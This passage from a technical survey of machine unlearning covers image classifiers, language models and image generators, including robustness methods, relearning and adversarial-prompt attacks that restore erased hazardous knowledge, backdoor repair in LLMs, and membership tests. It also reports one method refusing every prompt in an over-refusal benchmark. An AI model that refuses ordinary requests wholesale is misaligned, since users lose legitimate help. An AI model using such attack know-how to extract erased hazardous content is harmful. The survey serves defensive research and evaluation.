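L(w_F) − [ max over e of L(w_F + e) − L(w_F) ],

which favours sharp minima. On the most memorised ImageNet images, this raised the score from 78.8 for ordinary NegGrad to 86.5.

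Overfitting can help NegGrad, but this finding does not carry over to AMUN. NegGrad overfits to the images the model has to forget, so the model gets those images wrong. AMUN can instead overfit to the nearby copies, which leaves the model's confidence on the originals intact. Overfitting is also risky under NegGrad, because a model that errs only on the exact image might recognise it again after a small crop or a little noise.

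A flat minimum for the retain set also need not be flat for the forget set, as *CoUn* (2025) points out. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compared three kinds of starting model on SVHN: an early checkpoint, a model trained with SAM, and one that had gone through grokking, a late improvement on test data long after the model has fitted its training data. The SAM model unlearned more stably than the early checkpoint, but the grokked model did best. The paper concludes that flatness explains only part of this, and attributes the rest to internal features that overlap less. (In language models, researchers seek flat minima mainly to make forgotten knowledge harder to restore.)

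Nobody appears to have tried SAM or AWP with AMUN. SAM computes two gradients per update, so with three attack radii it would raise AMUN's total computation from 14% of retraining to 21%.

### Softening the training targets

Cross-entropy with an ordinary label keeps falling as the model's confidence in that label rises, which pushes the model to become steeper around a copy. Label smoothing removes this pressure by spreading a small share s of the target over all k classes. The correct class gets 1 − s + s/k and every other class gets s/k. With ten classes and s = 0.1, the targets are 91% and 1%.

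In the two-class example, s = 0.1 sets the targets at 95% A for the original and 95% B for the copy. The model can reach both without becoming steeper. With ordinary labels, it ends up 97% confident in A, and doubling its steepness would raise this to 99.9%. With smoothed labels, the best value is 95% in either case.

The right amount of smoothing is unknown and differs between images. A retrained model is almost certain about some unseen images and wrong about others. If smoothing left the unlearned model about 95% confident on every forgotten image, an attacker could look for that unusual uniformity.

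Self-distillation takes its softer targets from an earlier version of the same network:

target = (1 − λ) · y + λ · p(x),

where y is the label with all its weight on one class, p(x) is the earlier network's output and λ sets the mixture. In unlearning, the earlier network is usually the original model, which still contains the trace. In the example, it gives the forgotten image 99.9% for A, so mixing in its answer barely changes the target. On the copy it gives B only 55%, so λ = 0.5 lowers the target from 100% to 77.5%. If only the copy has this softer target, the model can meet it and still be 99.7% confident in A on the original. It has less reason to memorise the copy, but it also forgets less. A teacher that never saw the forget set avoids this problem.

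RCAD, short for reducing confidence along adversarial directions, softens the model's answers away from the training images. Setlur and colleagues proposed it in 2022 under the title *Adversarial Unlearning*, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues point out that it is a regulariser and not an unlearning method. It takes a large step from each training image in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the model to be unsure at the new point x̃:

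L(x, y) − λ · H(p(x̃)).

H is the entropy of the model's answer, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. AMUN instead uses close copies and makes the model more confident in a particular wrong class. RCAD also applies to all the training data, so it does not treat the images to be forgotten differently. It might reduce the difference in confidence between seen and unseen images before a deletion request arrives, as clipping does, but this would need to be tested with a membership attack.

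## Language models and image generators

Operators of language models and image generators often want to remove knowledge or a visual concept, such as the plot of a novel or a painter's style, rather than the influence of particular photographs. The adversarial example is then usually a prompt that makes the model reproduce the forgotten material. Several methods train against such prompts, or against similar changes inside the model, but a model can learn to resist the attacks used in training while keeping the knowledge.

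### What changes when the input is text

PGD changes its input in small steps, such as brightening a pixel slightly, but an attack on text can only swap one token (a word or part of a word) for another. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to replace one token and 195 billion ways to replace two. Many methods therefore attack the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which can be changed in small steps.

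The training target also differs from AMUN's. AMUN trains a model to be more confident in its own error, whereas here the model is trained not to give the forgotten answer in response to attack inputs that would recover it. This is ordinary adversarial training with a different goal, so the evidence on how adversarial training overfits applies more directly here than to AMUN.

Researchers often have no retrained model to compare an unlearned model with. Nobody has listed the documents that contain knowledge about dangerous biology, for instance, and retraining a large model takes too much compute. Researchers instead measure how well the unlearned model answers questions. A common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, where guessing gives a score of 25%. A retrained model might score higher than that by working out some answers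 from what it still knows.

A model can also score low because it refuses to answer. It may learn to decline English questions about a novel but still answer them in Spanish or when they are reworded. This resembles memorising the perturbations.

### Perturbing activations instead of prompts

Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks a language model's activations, the internal values that each layer passes to the next. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a function f, which turns text into activations, and a function g, which turns activations into probabilities for the next token. For a forget text with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, PGD looks for a perturbation δ that makes the text as likely as possible:

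min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −Σⱼ log P( tⱼ | g(f(t₁…tⱼ₋₁) + δ) ).

With this perturbation in place, training makes the same text unlikely. A second term keeps the retained text s likely when there is no perturbation:

forget loss = −Σⱼ log( 1 − P( tⱼ | g(f(t₁…tⱼ₋₁) + δ) ) )

retain loss = −Σⱼ log P( sⱼ | g(f(s₁…sⱼ₋₁)) ).

Training minimises the sum of the forget loss and the retain term. The forget loss for a token is 0.69 when its probability is 50% and 0.01 when its probability is 1%, so training pushes the probability down less strongly once the token is unlikely. Gradient ascent has no such limit. The retain term protects general ability, as retained images do in AMUN. In experiments on harmful requests, a version of this term that penalises any difference between the current and original models' answers to harmless prompts generally preserved performance better.

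Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to two unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. One was a form of gradient ascent that uses the forget loss above without the perturbation. The other, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the activations for forget texts towards a random vector and keeps other activations close to their original values. They then ran a relearning attack, which fine-tunes the unlearned model on a little of the forgotten material. The attack trained on the same two forget texts up to 20 times.

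LAT lowered the scores after unlearning, but it did not reduce the number of points the model regained through relearning. On the biology questions, the original model scored 62.5%. Gradient ascent lowered this to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%. Relearning raised the scores to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it, gains of 25.6 and 28.5 points. On the computer security questions, RMU regained 6.6 points both with and without LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues report that relearning closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without LAT and 59.9% with it. Some of this difference arises because the gap is larger with LAT, which starts from a lower score.

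The researchers also tested whether a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books would reveal knowledge of them under other kinds of prompts. In Spanish, unlearning without LAT had already lowered the score for familiarity with the books from 0.683 to 0.038, and LAT lowered it further to 0.012. When the prompt included a summary, LAT lowered the score from 0.116 to 0.039. LAT also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 45.6% to 43.9%.

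A perturbation of the activations may not correspond to anything a prompt could produce. In a further test, the researchers scaled the perturbations to match how activations vary between the original books and a version with generic names and details. The loss of general ability disappeared, but so did most of the benefit, with the summary score falling only from 0.130 to 0.119. The researchers also trained a small set of added weights in this test instead of the whole model, so the scaling may not be the only cause.

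LAT had a clearer advantage on backdoors with unknown triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues repaired five language models, each with a planted trigger phrase that led to harmful answers. For one model, a safety score on prompts with the trigger rose from −6.95 to −1.27 after ordinary preference training and to 2.78 after the same training with LAT. They measured success on the planted triggers, so the results do not rule out alternative triggers like those found in image networks.

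Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, later found that a model unlearned using RMU with LAT withstood reworded questions but had lost some general ability. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, fine-tuned such a model for 50 steps on 100 samples of the Harry Potter text it had unlearned. Its score for reciting the books word for word rose from 1.0 to 93.9, compared with a rise from 0.4 to 91.9 without LAT. LAT, which perturbs activations during training, gave no protection here against an attacker who changes the weights.

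### Making the forgetting harder to undo

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, train directly against changes to the weights. They apply the sharpness-aware update (SAM) to the forget loss ℓ_f and leave the retain loss ℓ_r as it is:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) + λ · ℓ_r(θ).

Here δ is a shift in the weights that represents relearning. To a first approximation, the inner maximum equals ℓ_f plus ρ times the norm of its gradient. A relearning attack increases ℓ_f by following that gradient, so a flatter forget loss should slow the attack.

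They tested this mainly with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the forget texts less likely relative to a reference model. They also compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the forget loss:

- Randomised smoothing averages the loss over random weight shifts.
- A gradient penalty adds the length of the gradient to the loss.
- Curvature regularisation penalises how much the gradient changes after a small step.
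- Weight averaging combines checkpoints from different points in training.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the WMDP biology questions, converted from the paper's scores. Lower is better, except in the MMLU column. The relearning attack used 20 or 60 forget samples for one epoch, or 20 samples for three epochs.

| Method | MMLU | No attack | 20 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, three epochs |
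|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| With SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
| With randomised smoothing | 41 | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 |
| With a gradient penalty | 45 | 27 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| With curvature regularisation | 43 | 25 | 38 | 57 | 48 |
| With weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 60 | 57 |

SAM resists relearning best, but retraining on 60 samples still restores most of what the model had forgotten. The model was Zephyr-7B, which Sheshadri and colleagues measured at 62.5% before unlearning, so the version with SAM regained about four-fifths of what it had lost. Smoothing therefore means that an attacker needs more data. Every version in the table also scores well below the original model's roughly 60% on MMLU.

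The size of the shift matters, as it did for adversarial weight perturbation. Fan and colleagues used ρ = 0.01. At 0.001, SAM helped little, and at 0.1 it interfered with the unlearning.

SAM and randomised smoothing also preserved the forgetting under adversarial prompts, although training had used none. NPO without either method lost much of its effect. The researchers compared the unlearned and original models token by token and found that NPO alone had barely changed the first few tokens of an answer, while NPO with smoothing had changed those tokens too.

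SAM had a smaller advantage when Yan and colleagues tested it on the Harry Potter text. After 100 steps of relearning on 100 samples, the verbatim recall score was 17.4 with SAM and 17.5 for NPO with a retain loss but no smoothing.

### Smoothing activations and weights together

Yan and colleagues designed PRISM to protect against both adversarial prompts and relearning. It starts with a probe, a small classifier that uses the original model's activations to classify text as harmless or undesired. They train the probe on normal activations and on versions perturbed with FGSM, so that it still recognises undesired text when the activations shift slightly.

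PRISM then freezes the probe and trains the language model until the probe classifies its activations for the forget texts as harmless. It combines this loss with one that resembles NPO's and applies SAM to the sum. If g_f is the gradient of the resulting forget loss and g_r the gradient of the retain loss, PRISM replaces g_f with

g_f − (⟨g_f, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r.

For example, let g_f = (−3, 4) and g_r = (1, 0). A step against g_f would increase the first weight and so raise the retain loss. The formula changes g_f to (0, 4), and a step against this new gradient leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order.

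The table shows how removing each part affects the results on the Harry Potter text. Lower recall of the forgotten text and higher retained knowledge are better.

| Version | Verbatim recall, 100 relearning steps | Factual recall, 100 relearning steps | Retained knowledge, no attack | Retained knowledge, 50 relearning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PRISM | 6.8 | 33.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| Without the probe | 11.1 | 41.0 | 36.5 | 24.4 |
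| Without SAM | 16.7 | 32.3 | 45.6 | 13.5 |
| Without the gradient correction | 15.7 | 29.1 | 32.6 | 1.3 |

All three parts of PRISM reduce verbatim recall, and the gradient correction reduces it about as much as SAM does. But the facts can be recovered about as easily as with simpler methods. After 100 steps, full PRISM scores 33.0 on factual recall, compared with 34.1 for NPO and 34.3 for a method that had hardly unlearned anything.

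The frozen probe's perturbed activations come from the original model and, like AMUN's stored copies, do not change as the model trains. The model could therefore learn to pass this probe while keeping the information in a form the probe does not detect. Yan and colleagues found that PRISM moved the forget texts farther into the probe's harmless region, but a new probe trained on the unlearned model would be a stronger test.

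PRISM may resist adversarial prompts partly because it refuses more often. On XSTest, a set of prompts meant to reveal excessive refusal, the refusal rate rose from 87.8% for the original model to 100% for PRISM. NPO had the same rate with and without SAM. The researchers attribute this to NPO suppressing nearby harmless content. They say that PRISM had the lowest attack success rate under every attack, but its rate in multi-turn conversations was 19.6%, slightly above the 18.8% of an earlier method.

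### Adversarial prompts for image generators

A text-to-image diffusion model has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and a UNet, which predicts the noise to remove at each step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, start from an earlier method called ESD. If n₀(c) is the original model's noise prediction for the concept c and n₀(∅) its prediction for an empty prompt, ESD trains the model to predict

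n₀(∅) − η · (n₀(c) − n₀(∅))

when the prompt names the concept. If the original predictions were 5 with the concept and 2 without it, and η is 1, the new target would be −1. The model then steers away from the concept when a prompt asks for it.

ESD trains on the plain name of the concept, and a modified prompt can often bring the images back. At each training step, Zhang and colleagues' AdvUnlearn searches for an adversarial prompt that makes the model being trained match the original model's noise prediction for the concept, then applies the ESD loss to that prompt. The search takes 30 gradient steps on the embedding of an extra token placed before the prompt.

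Adversarial prompts alone damaged the quality of other images, so the researchers added a regulariser:

γ · E ‖n(c̃) − n₀(c̃)‖².

n is the model in training, and c̃ is one of 243 harmless prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by an everyday object. A language model filtered out prompts related to the concept being removed. The table gives results for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Attack success is the share of adversarial test prompts that produce nudity. FID measures how far the statistics of other generated images are from those of real photographs. Lower is better for both.

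| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | UNet | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial prompts | UNet | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | UNet | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Training the UNet on adversarial prompts reduced attack success by about 30 points, but adding the regulariser raised it again by 21. Training the text encoder instead worked much better, but it leaves the UNet unchanged, so someone with the model's files can make it draw the concept again by restoring the original text encoder.

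Using a one-step attack in training reduced the time per update from 78.57 to 12.13 seconds and did not cause a collapse like catastrophic overfitting. Attack success under the stronger test attack rose only from 21.13% to 28.87%.

The result depends more on the type of test attack. AdvUnlearn did best against attacks that have to use real words. For nudity, two of these succeeded 3.52% and 5.63% of the time, while the test attack in the table succeeded 21.13% of the time. An attack that instead learns a new token from example images of the concept succeeded 39.44% of the time. Switching from the table's attack to this one raised the success rate from 2% to 28% for Van Gogh's style and from 6% to 36% for churches.

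These differences could mean that the model overfitted to the training attack. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a learned token can represent objects the model has never seen, so some attacks may succeed because of the example images and not because of anything left in the model. Running the same attack on a generator trained without the concept would show how often this happens.

### Erasing one word or a whole concept

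*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial prompts still succeed against AdvUnlearn 64.79% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had published the same figure for the UNet version of AdvUnlearn. The success rate against the text-encoder version was 21.13%, so the comparison in *AEGIS* understates how well AdvUnlearn performs at its best.

Li and colleagues suspect that the erasure target is the cause, because ESD trains on one word but a concept covers many related words. They compared the noise predictions for "nudity" with those for four related words and found that "naked" was close, while "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were farther away. After ESD had erased "nudity", the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" had moved far from the originals, while those for the other three words had moved much less.

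The paper also proves that a successful erasure must move the prediction for the trained word. If the squared distance between the original prediction and the target is Δ, and training brings the squared distance to the target down to at most δ, then the prediction must have moved by a squared distance of at least

(√Δ − √δ)².

With Δ = 9 and δ = 1, this is 4. However, the bound applies only to the word used in training, not to related words.

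The researchers suggest that adversarial prompts work because they land near the centre of the concept, which training on a single word leaves partly intact. They describe this as a guess. Their remedy replaces the word in ESD's target with a learned token c′, updated by

c′ ← c′ − β · sign( ∇ [ ‖n₀(c′) − n(c)‖² + ‖n₀(c′) − n₀(c)‖² ] ).

This moves c′ towards both the current and original predictions for the concept, and training then steers the model away from c′. The table shows the effect on nudity, first with ordinary prompts and then after an attack has optimised them.

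| Method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.42% | 76.05% |
| AdvUnlearn | 15.45% | 64.79% |
| ESD with the learned target | 6.38% | 26.06% |
| AdvUnlearn with the learned target | 1.41% | 5.63% |

The learned target helps more than adversarial prompts do, and it helps even when nobody attacks the model. This fits the explanation that erasing one word is not enough, but it does not prove that the learned token is at the centre of the concept.

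The full method, AEGIS, uses no retained images or prompts. It uses the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to limit how far the weights θ move from their original values θ₀. When the gradient of this penalty opposes the erasure, AEGIS removes the opposing part of the gradient. This gives erasure priority, whereas PRISM corrects the forget gradient to protect retained knowledge.

### Questions that training did not cover

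Two evaluations of language models tested whether forgetting extends to new wordings. Jang and colleagues evaluated eight unlearning methods by applying fixed changes to the WMDP biology questions. They turned the questions into conversations or poems, translated them, removed technical terms, and added unrelated text in several languages.

Most unlearning methods withstood the tests, but ELM did not. Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the original questions correctly before unlearning and about 30% after ELM. When the researchers added unrelated text in one particular language, accuracy rose to 57.3%, reversing about three-quarters of the drop. With that text added, probes trained on the model's activations could also recover the answers. These results show that ELM suppressed the model's answers to ordinary questions without removing the underlying knowledge.

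RMU also scored about 30%, but for a different reason. Only 40% of its answers were in the required format, and about 40% of those were correct. The researchers counted every other answer as a guess worth 25%, which gives 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%. The low score partly reflects garbled output, but probes found no meaningful information about the answers inside the model, and no rewording raised its score much.

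RMU did much worse against attacks that adapt to the model's answers. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) used TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are fictitious, researchers can train a reference model without data on the ones to be forgotten. The study used four methods, including RMU and NPO, to make models forget two authors and 40 questions about them. Several of these models scored above 0.91 for similarity to the reference model, which suggests almost complete forgetting.

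A second language model then wrote adversarial prompts and revised them based on how much of the answer leaked. The attacks succeeded between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time across the four methods, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. Plain questions in seven other languages leaked only 2.95%. The model had learned about the authors in English, so this low figure is reassuring only if it could answer in those languages before unlearning.

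The high success rates also call for caution. An automated judge counted any attack with a leakage score above 0.2 as successful, and its verdicts agreed with human assessments in seven of the ten cases checked. Some attacks used multiple choice or an unfinished sentence, which can reveal part of the answer. The clearest baseline is the same attacks' success rate on a model that never learned about the two authors.

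### Shallow forgetting and overfitting to the attack

Many of these failures came from forgetting that was shallow from the start. They cannot be overfitting to a training attack, because ESD, NPO, ELM and all four methods that Gupta and colleagues attacked were trained without one.

Relearning provides further evidence of this. In the gradient ascent experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, relearning on just two forget texts raised the score on the biology questions from 37.4% back to 63.0%. Two texts are unlikely to contain answers to a quarter of a large test, so most of that knowledge was probably still in the model. Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned unlearned models on news articles, school mathematics and film reviews. This data contains no hazardous biology, so any knowledge that returns must already have been in the model. SAM preserved more of the forgetting in these tests too.

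If a method trains against an attack, as LAT and AdvUnlearn do, the operator can compare attack success rates before and after that training. Suppose the training attack and a different attack both succeed 70% of the time at first. If the training attack's rate falls to 5% but the other's falls only to 65%, the model has overfitted to the training attack. If the rates fall only to 60% and 65%, adversarial training has barely worked and the forgetting is still shallow. The operator should also run the training attack on prompts left out of training, because a model can overfit to particular prompts as well as to a type of attack.

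## Testing whether the data was forgotten or the perturbations memorised

An operator who has unlearned data from a classifier can check the result with four tests, starting with the easiest to run. The tests need images not used in training or in choosing the checkpoint.

### Four tests in order

The first test compares the model's confidence in the correct class on forgotten and unseen images. Log-odds show the difference better than probabilities, since 99% and 99.9% look almost the same but have log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9. The operator should also measure accuracy on the retain and test sets. If either has fallen sharply, the model is broadly damaged and the other tests are unnecessary.

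The forgotten and unseen images need the same mix of classes. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) points out that an attack may otherwise succeed just by recognising the most common class in the forget set. Suppose cats make up 80% of the forget set but only 10% of the unseen images, and the model is always less confident about cats than about any other class. If the images are otherwise indistinguishable, even a retrained model would have a forget-test AUC of 15%.

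The second test compares the model's average loss on the stored adversarial copies with its average loss on new ones. Operators can also use this comparison to decide when to stop training. A retrained model has trained on neither set, so its average loss should be about the same on both. A large difference after unlearning doesn't prove that a trace remains, since the model may still have lost the right amount of confidence in the originals, but it helps explain a trace that the other tests find.

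The third test is a strong membership inference attack, such as RMIA, which can find a trace that average confidence hides.

The fourth test compares the unlearned model with several retrained ones, since retrained models also differ from each other by chance. It makes most sense as a rehearsal, because an operator who has retrained the model for a real request can simply use the retrained model. In the rehearsal, the operator picks a random forget set of the expected size and runs all four tests, then relies mainly on the first two for real requests. The rehearsal may overestimate how well unlearning works if the real requests involve more unusual images.

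Passing the tests after one request also does not guarantee passing them after later ones. In the experiment with five successive requests, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that unlearning became less effective each time. When AMUN fine-tunes on the retain set, it raises the model's confidence on images that may later have to be forgotten. Without the retain set, the model becomes less accurate with each request.

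### What each failure looks like

The table shows the typical pattern for each outcome. Real results can be less clear, and a model can have more than one problem.

| Outcome | Confidence on forgotten images | Loss on adversarial copies | Forget-test AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful unlearning | Similar to unseen images | Usually similar on stored and new copies | About 50% | Close to a retrained model on all sets |
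| Memorised perturbations | Higher than on unseen images | Very low on stored copies, much higher on new ones | Above 50% | Too high on the forget set, normal elsewhere |
| Too little forgetting | Higher than on unseen images | Similar on both, and close to its starting value | Above 50% | Too high on the forget set, normal elsewhere |
| Too much forgetting | Lower than on unseen images | Often low on both | Below 50% | Too low on the forget set, normal elsewhere |
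| General damage | Low on all images | No typical pattern | Can be about 50% | Low on the retain and test sets |

Only the second test distinguishes memorising the perturbations from forgetting too little. The difference matters because more training may help a model that has forgotten too little, but it can make memorising worse.

In an invented case, a hospital removes 2,000 scans from a classifier and tests it on 2,000 unseen scans with the same mix of diagnoses. This is a rehearsal, so the hospital also has retrained models.

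| Measure | Original | First attempt | Second attempt | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on forgotten scans | 99.5% | 97.0% | 86.9% | 91.2% |
| Confidence on unseen scans | 91.5% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Loss on stored copies | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Loss on new copies | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Forget-test AUC | 66% | 59% | 44% | 50% |
| Accuracy on the forget set | 100% | 98.1% | 87.5% | 92.3% |
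| Accuracy on the retain set | 100% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 92.5% | 91.9% | 91.6% | 92.2% |

After the first attempt, the model is still 6.2 points more confident on forgotten scans than on unseen ones, so a trace of the forgotten data remains. The attack's AUC confirms this: it is 59%, down from 66% before unlearning but still above 50%. Test accuracy has barely changed, which rules out general damage. The loss on the stored copies has fallen almost to zero while the loss on new copies has risen, so the model has memorised the perturbations.

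For the second attempt, the hospital starts again from the original model, trains for fewer epochs and gives the copies more weight. The losses on stored and new copies are now close, so memorising the stored copies is no longer the main problem. But the model is 3.6 points less confident on forgotten scans than on unseen ones, and the AUC is 44%. The model has forgotten too much, so the hospital should next try giving the copies less weight.

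### How RMIA scores an image

RMIA, which Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri introduced in 2024, compares the model being tested with reference models trained on different random parts of the data. Let p(x) be the tested model's confidence in the correct class of an image x, and p̄(x) the average confidence of the reference models. The attack compares x with many other images z from the same population, and its score is the share of them for which

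( p(x) / p̄(x) ) / ( p(z) / p̄(z) ) ≥ γ.

Dividing by p̄(x) adjusts for how difficult the image is. If every model is 99% confident about an easy picture of a ship, the ratio is about 1 whether or not the tested model trained on it. High confidence from the tested model is stronger evidence that it trained on an image when the other models' confidence is low.

For example, suppose the tested model is 96% confident on an image and the reference models average 60%, a ratio of 1.6. Four comparison images have ratios of 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.1. With γ = 2, the value used for AMUN, the image's ratio must be at least twice a comparison image's. This is true for the first two, so the score is 50%. The attack scores every forgotten and unseen image this way, and the two sets of scores give the forget-test AUC.

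Training the 128 reference models for AMUN took about 71 times as much computation as retraining once, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained another 128 to test the clipped models. Fewer may be enough, since *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) notes that RMIA outperforms earlier attacks even with very few reference models. Training four would take a little over twice the computation of retraining once.

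### Why an AUC below 50% reveals a deletion

As with the transferred copies, an attacker can exploit an AUC below 50% by reversing their guesses and picking the images with unusually low scores as the forgotten ones. A model that had never seen these images would score them like any other unseen images, so unusually low confidence suggests that someone lowered it on purpose.

The attacker needs to know whether forgotten images score higher or lower than unseen ones. One way to find out is to train a similar model, apply the same unlearning method to it, and compare the scores of the two groups.

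An AUC slightly below 50% may be due to chance. With 5,000 images of each kind, the standard error is 0.6 points, so an AUC of 49.5% is within one standard error of 50%. The 47.18% that AMUN reached on adversarially trained models is almost five standard errors below 50%.

### What averages can hide

An AUC of 50% can also result from two opposite failures that cancel out. Suppose half of the forgotten images score higher than every unseen image and the other half score lower than every unseen image. The AUC is then exactly 50%, but an attacker who picks out the extreme scores finds every forgotten image.

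A small group of exposed images barely changes the AUC. If an attack identifies 1% of the forgotten images with certainty and only guesses about the rest, the AUC is 50.5%, even though 50 images in a forget set of 5,000 would be fully exposed. The detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate shows the exposure more clearly. If the attack wrongly flags only 0.1% of unseen images, it detects about 1.1% of the forgotten ones, eleven times as many as guessing would.

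The average gap hides even more, because it combines the attack with three accuracies. Suppose two methods differ from retraining by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Forget-test AUC | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the AUC is above 50% in both cases, method A leaves more than half of the 14-point trace on CIFAR-10, while method B leaves about a seventh. Even an intact trace would add only 3.5 points to the average gap through the AUC. The average gap also ignores the direction of each difference. In the hospital case, it falls from 3.9 to 3.1 between the two attempts, although the model goes from forgetting too little to forgetting too much.

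Averaging over repeated runs can hide failures too. Two runs with AUCs of 45% and 55% have a mean of 50%, but forgotten images are detectable in both. This is unlikely to explain AMUN's AUC near 50%, because its results varied little between runs. Operators should still set a separate limit for each measure and apply it to every run.

### When the model has to forget a whole class

In class unlearning, the forget set contains every training image of one class. A model retrained without those images never predicts that class, so its accuracy on the forget set is zero. Its errors still follow a pattern. For example, a CIFAR-10 model trained without car images labels most cars as trucks. An observer can therefore tell that an unlearned model has been altered if it spreads its predictions for cars across other classes.

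The class membership inference attack (CMIA) in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* tests for this pattern. For each remaining class, it trains a small classifier to separate test images of that class from other images, using only the model's raw score (logit) for the class. It then counts how many images of the forgotten class each classifier accepts. The nearest neighbour is the class whose classifier accepts the most in retrained models. The attack compares the acceptance rate for that class in the unlearned and retrained models.

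The same paper proposes tilted reweighting (TREW), which trains the model to make the mistakes a retrained model would make. TREW first removes the forgotten class f from the original model's answer and rescales the other probabilities:

p̃(y|x) = p(y|x) / (1 − p(f|x)).

It then favours classes similar to the forgotten one:

q(y|x) = p̃(y|x) · exp(β·s_y) / Σⱼ p̃(j|x) · exp(β·s_j).

Here s_y is the similarity between class y and the forgotten class, calculated from the weights that produce their logits, and β sets the strength of the tilt. For example, suppose the original model assigns a picture of a car probabilities of 90% for car, 5% for truck and 5% for cat. Removing car and rescaling gives truck and cat 50% each. If their similarities to car are 0.3 and 0.1 and β is 10, the value used in the experiments, the target becomes 88% truck and 12% cat. TREW fine-tunes the model on these targets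 for the forgotten class and on the correct labels for the other classes.

The table shows CMIA's acceptance rates for ResNet-18 models. The closer a method's rate is to that of retraining, the better. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Data, forgotten class and neighbour | Retrained | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent | SalUn | TREW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 and 3 | 74.61% | 58.67% | 19.28% | 7.39% | 71.25% |
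| CIFAR-10, car and truck | 90.10% | 76.65% | 17.14% | 6.51% | 83.63% |
| CIFAR-100, beaver and shrew | 74.87% | 56.76% | 14.42% | 6.53% | 71.42% |

SalUn's results show why the usual scores are not enough to establish forgetting. In a broader CIFAR-10 comparison, SalUn reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and scored 96.33% on an ordinary membership attack, close to the retrained model's 100%. But its CMIA rate was 9.62%, far below the retrained model's 95.27%.

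TREW's advantage is smaller under U-LiRA, an attack that was not designed alongside it. U-LiRA trains additional models, applies unlearning to some and retrains others, and learns to tell the two kinds apart. With three models of each kind, its accuracy was 71.12% against TREW, 71.91% against SCRUB and 72.57% against fine-tuning, where 50% would be ideal. A variant of TREW that updates only two randomly chosen layers did better, lowering the accuracy to 67.72%. The abstract's claim that TREW reduces the gap to retraining by 19% under U-LiRA refers to this variant; the full version reduces the gap by about 4%.

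The paper also reports an average gap in which differences in opposite directions cancel out. TREW's retain accuracy is 0.55 points below retraining and its CMIA rate is 0.55 points above, so these differences add nothing to the reported gap of 0.59. The gap is 0.86 with absolute differences, which is still the lowest in the comparison.

### How far to trust a membership attack

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of attack matters. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) argues that simple attacks are good enough for comparing methods, because in earlier experiments they generally ranked pairs of methods the same way as U-LiRA. But Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, found that the attack used can change the ranking. They compared SalUn with another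 method, SFR-on, on CIFAR-100. Under the strongest attacks, SFR-on was generally closer to retraining when the model forgot one class or up to a tenth of the data, and SalUn was closer when it forgot half. Other attacks sometimes reversed these results.

Two attacks can rank methods in the same order but give different estimates of how much of the trace remains. The ranking may be enough for a researcher comparing methods, but an operator has to know whether a particular model is safe to use.

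Which attack is strongest also depends on the measure. The table shows how well three attacks identified the training data of ordinary ResNet-18 models. LiRA is the attack that U-LiRA adapts, and the confidence attack uses a threshold for each class. Accuracy is measured on equal numbers of seen and unseen images, and detection is the share of training images identified at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

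| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 detection | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMIA | 56.53% | 0.00% | 75.26% | 9.44% |
| LiRA | 59.19% | 1.38% | 74.15% | 2.50% |
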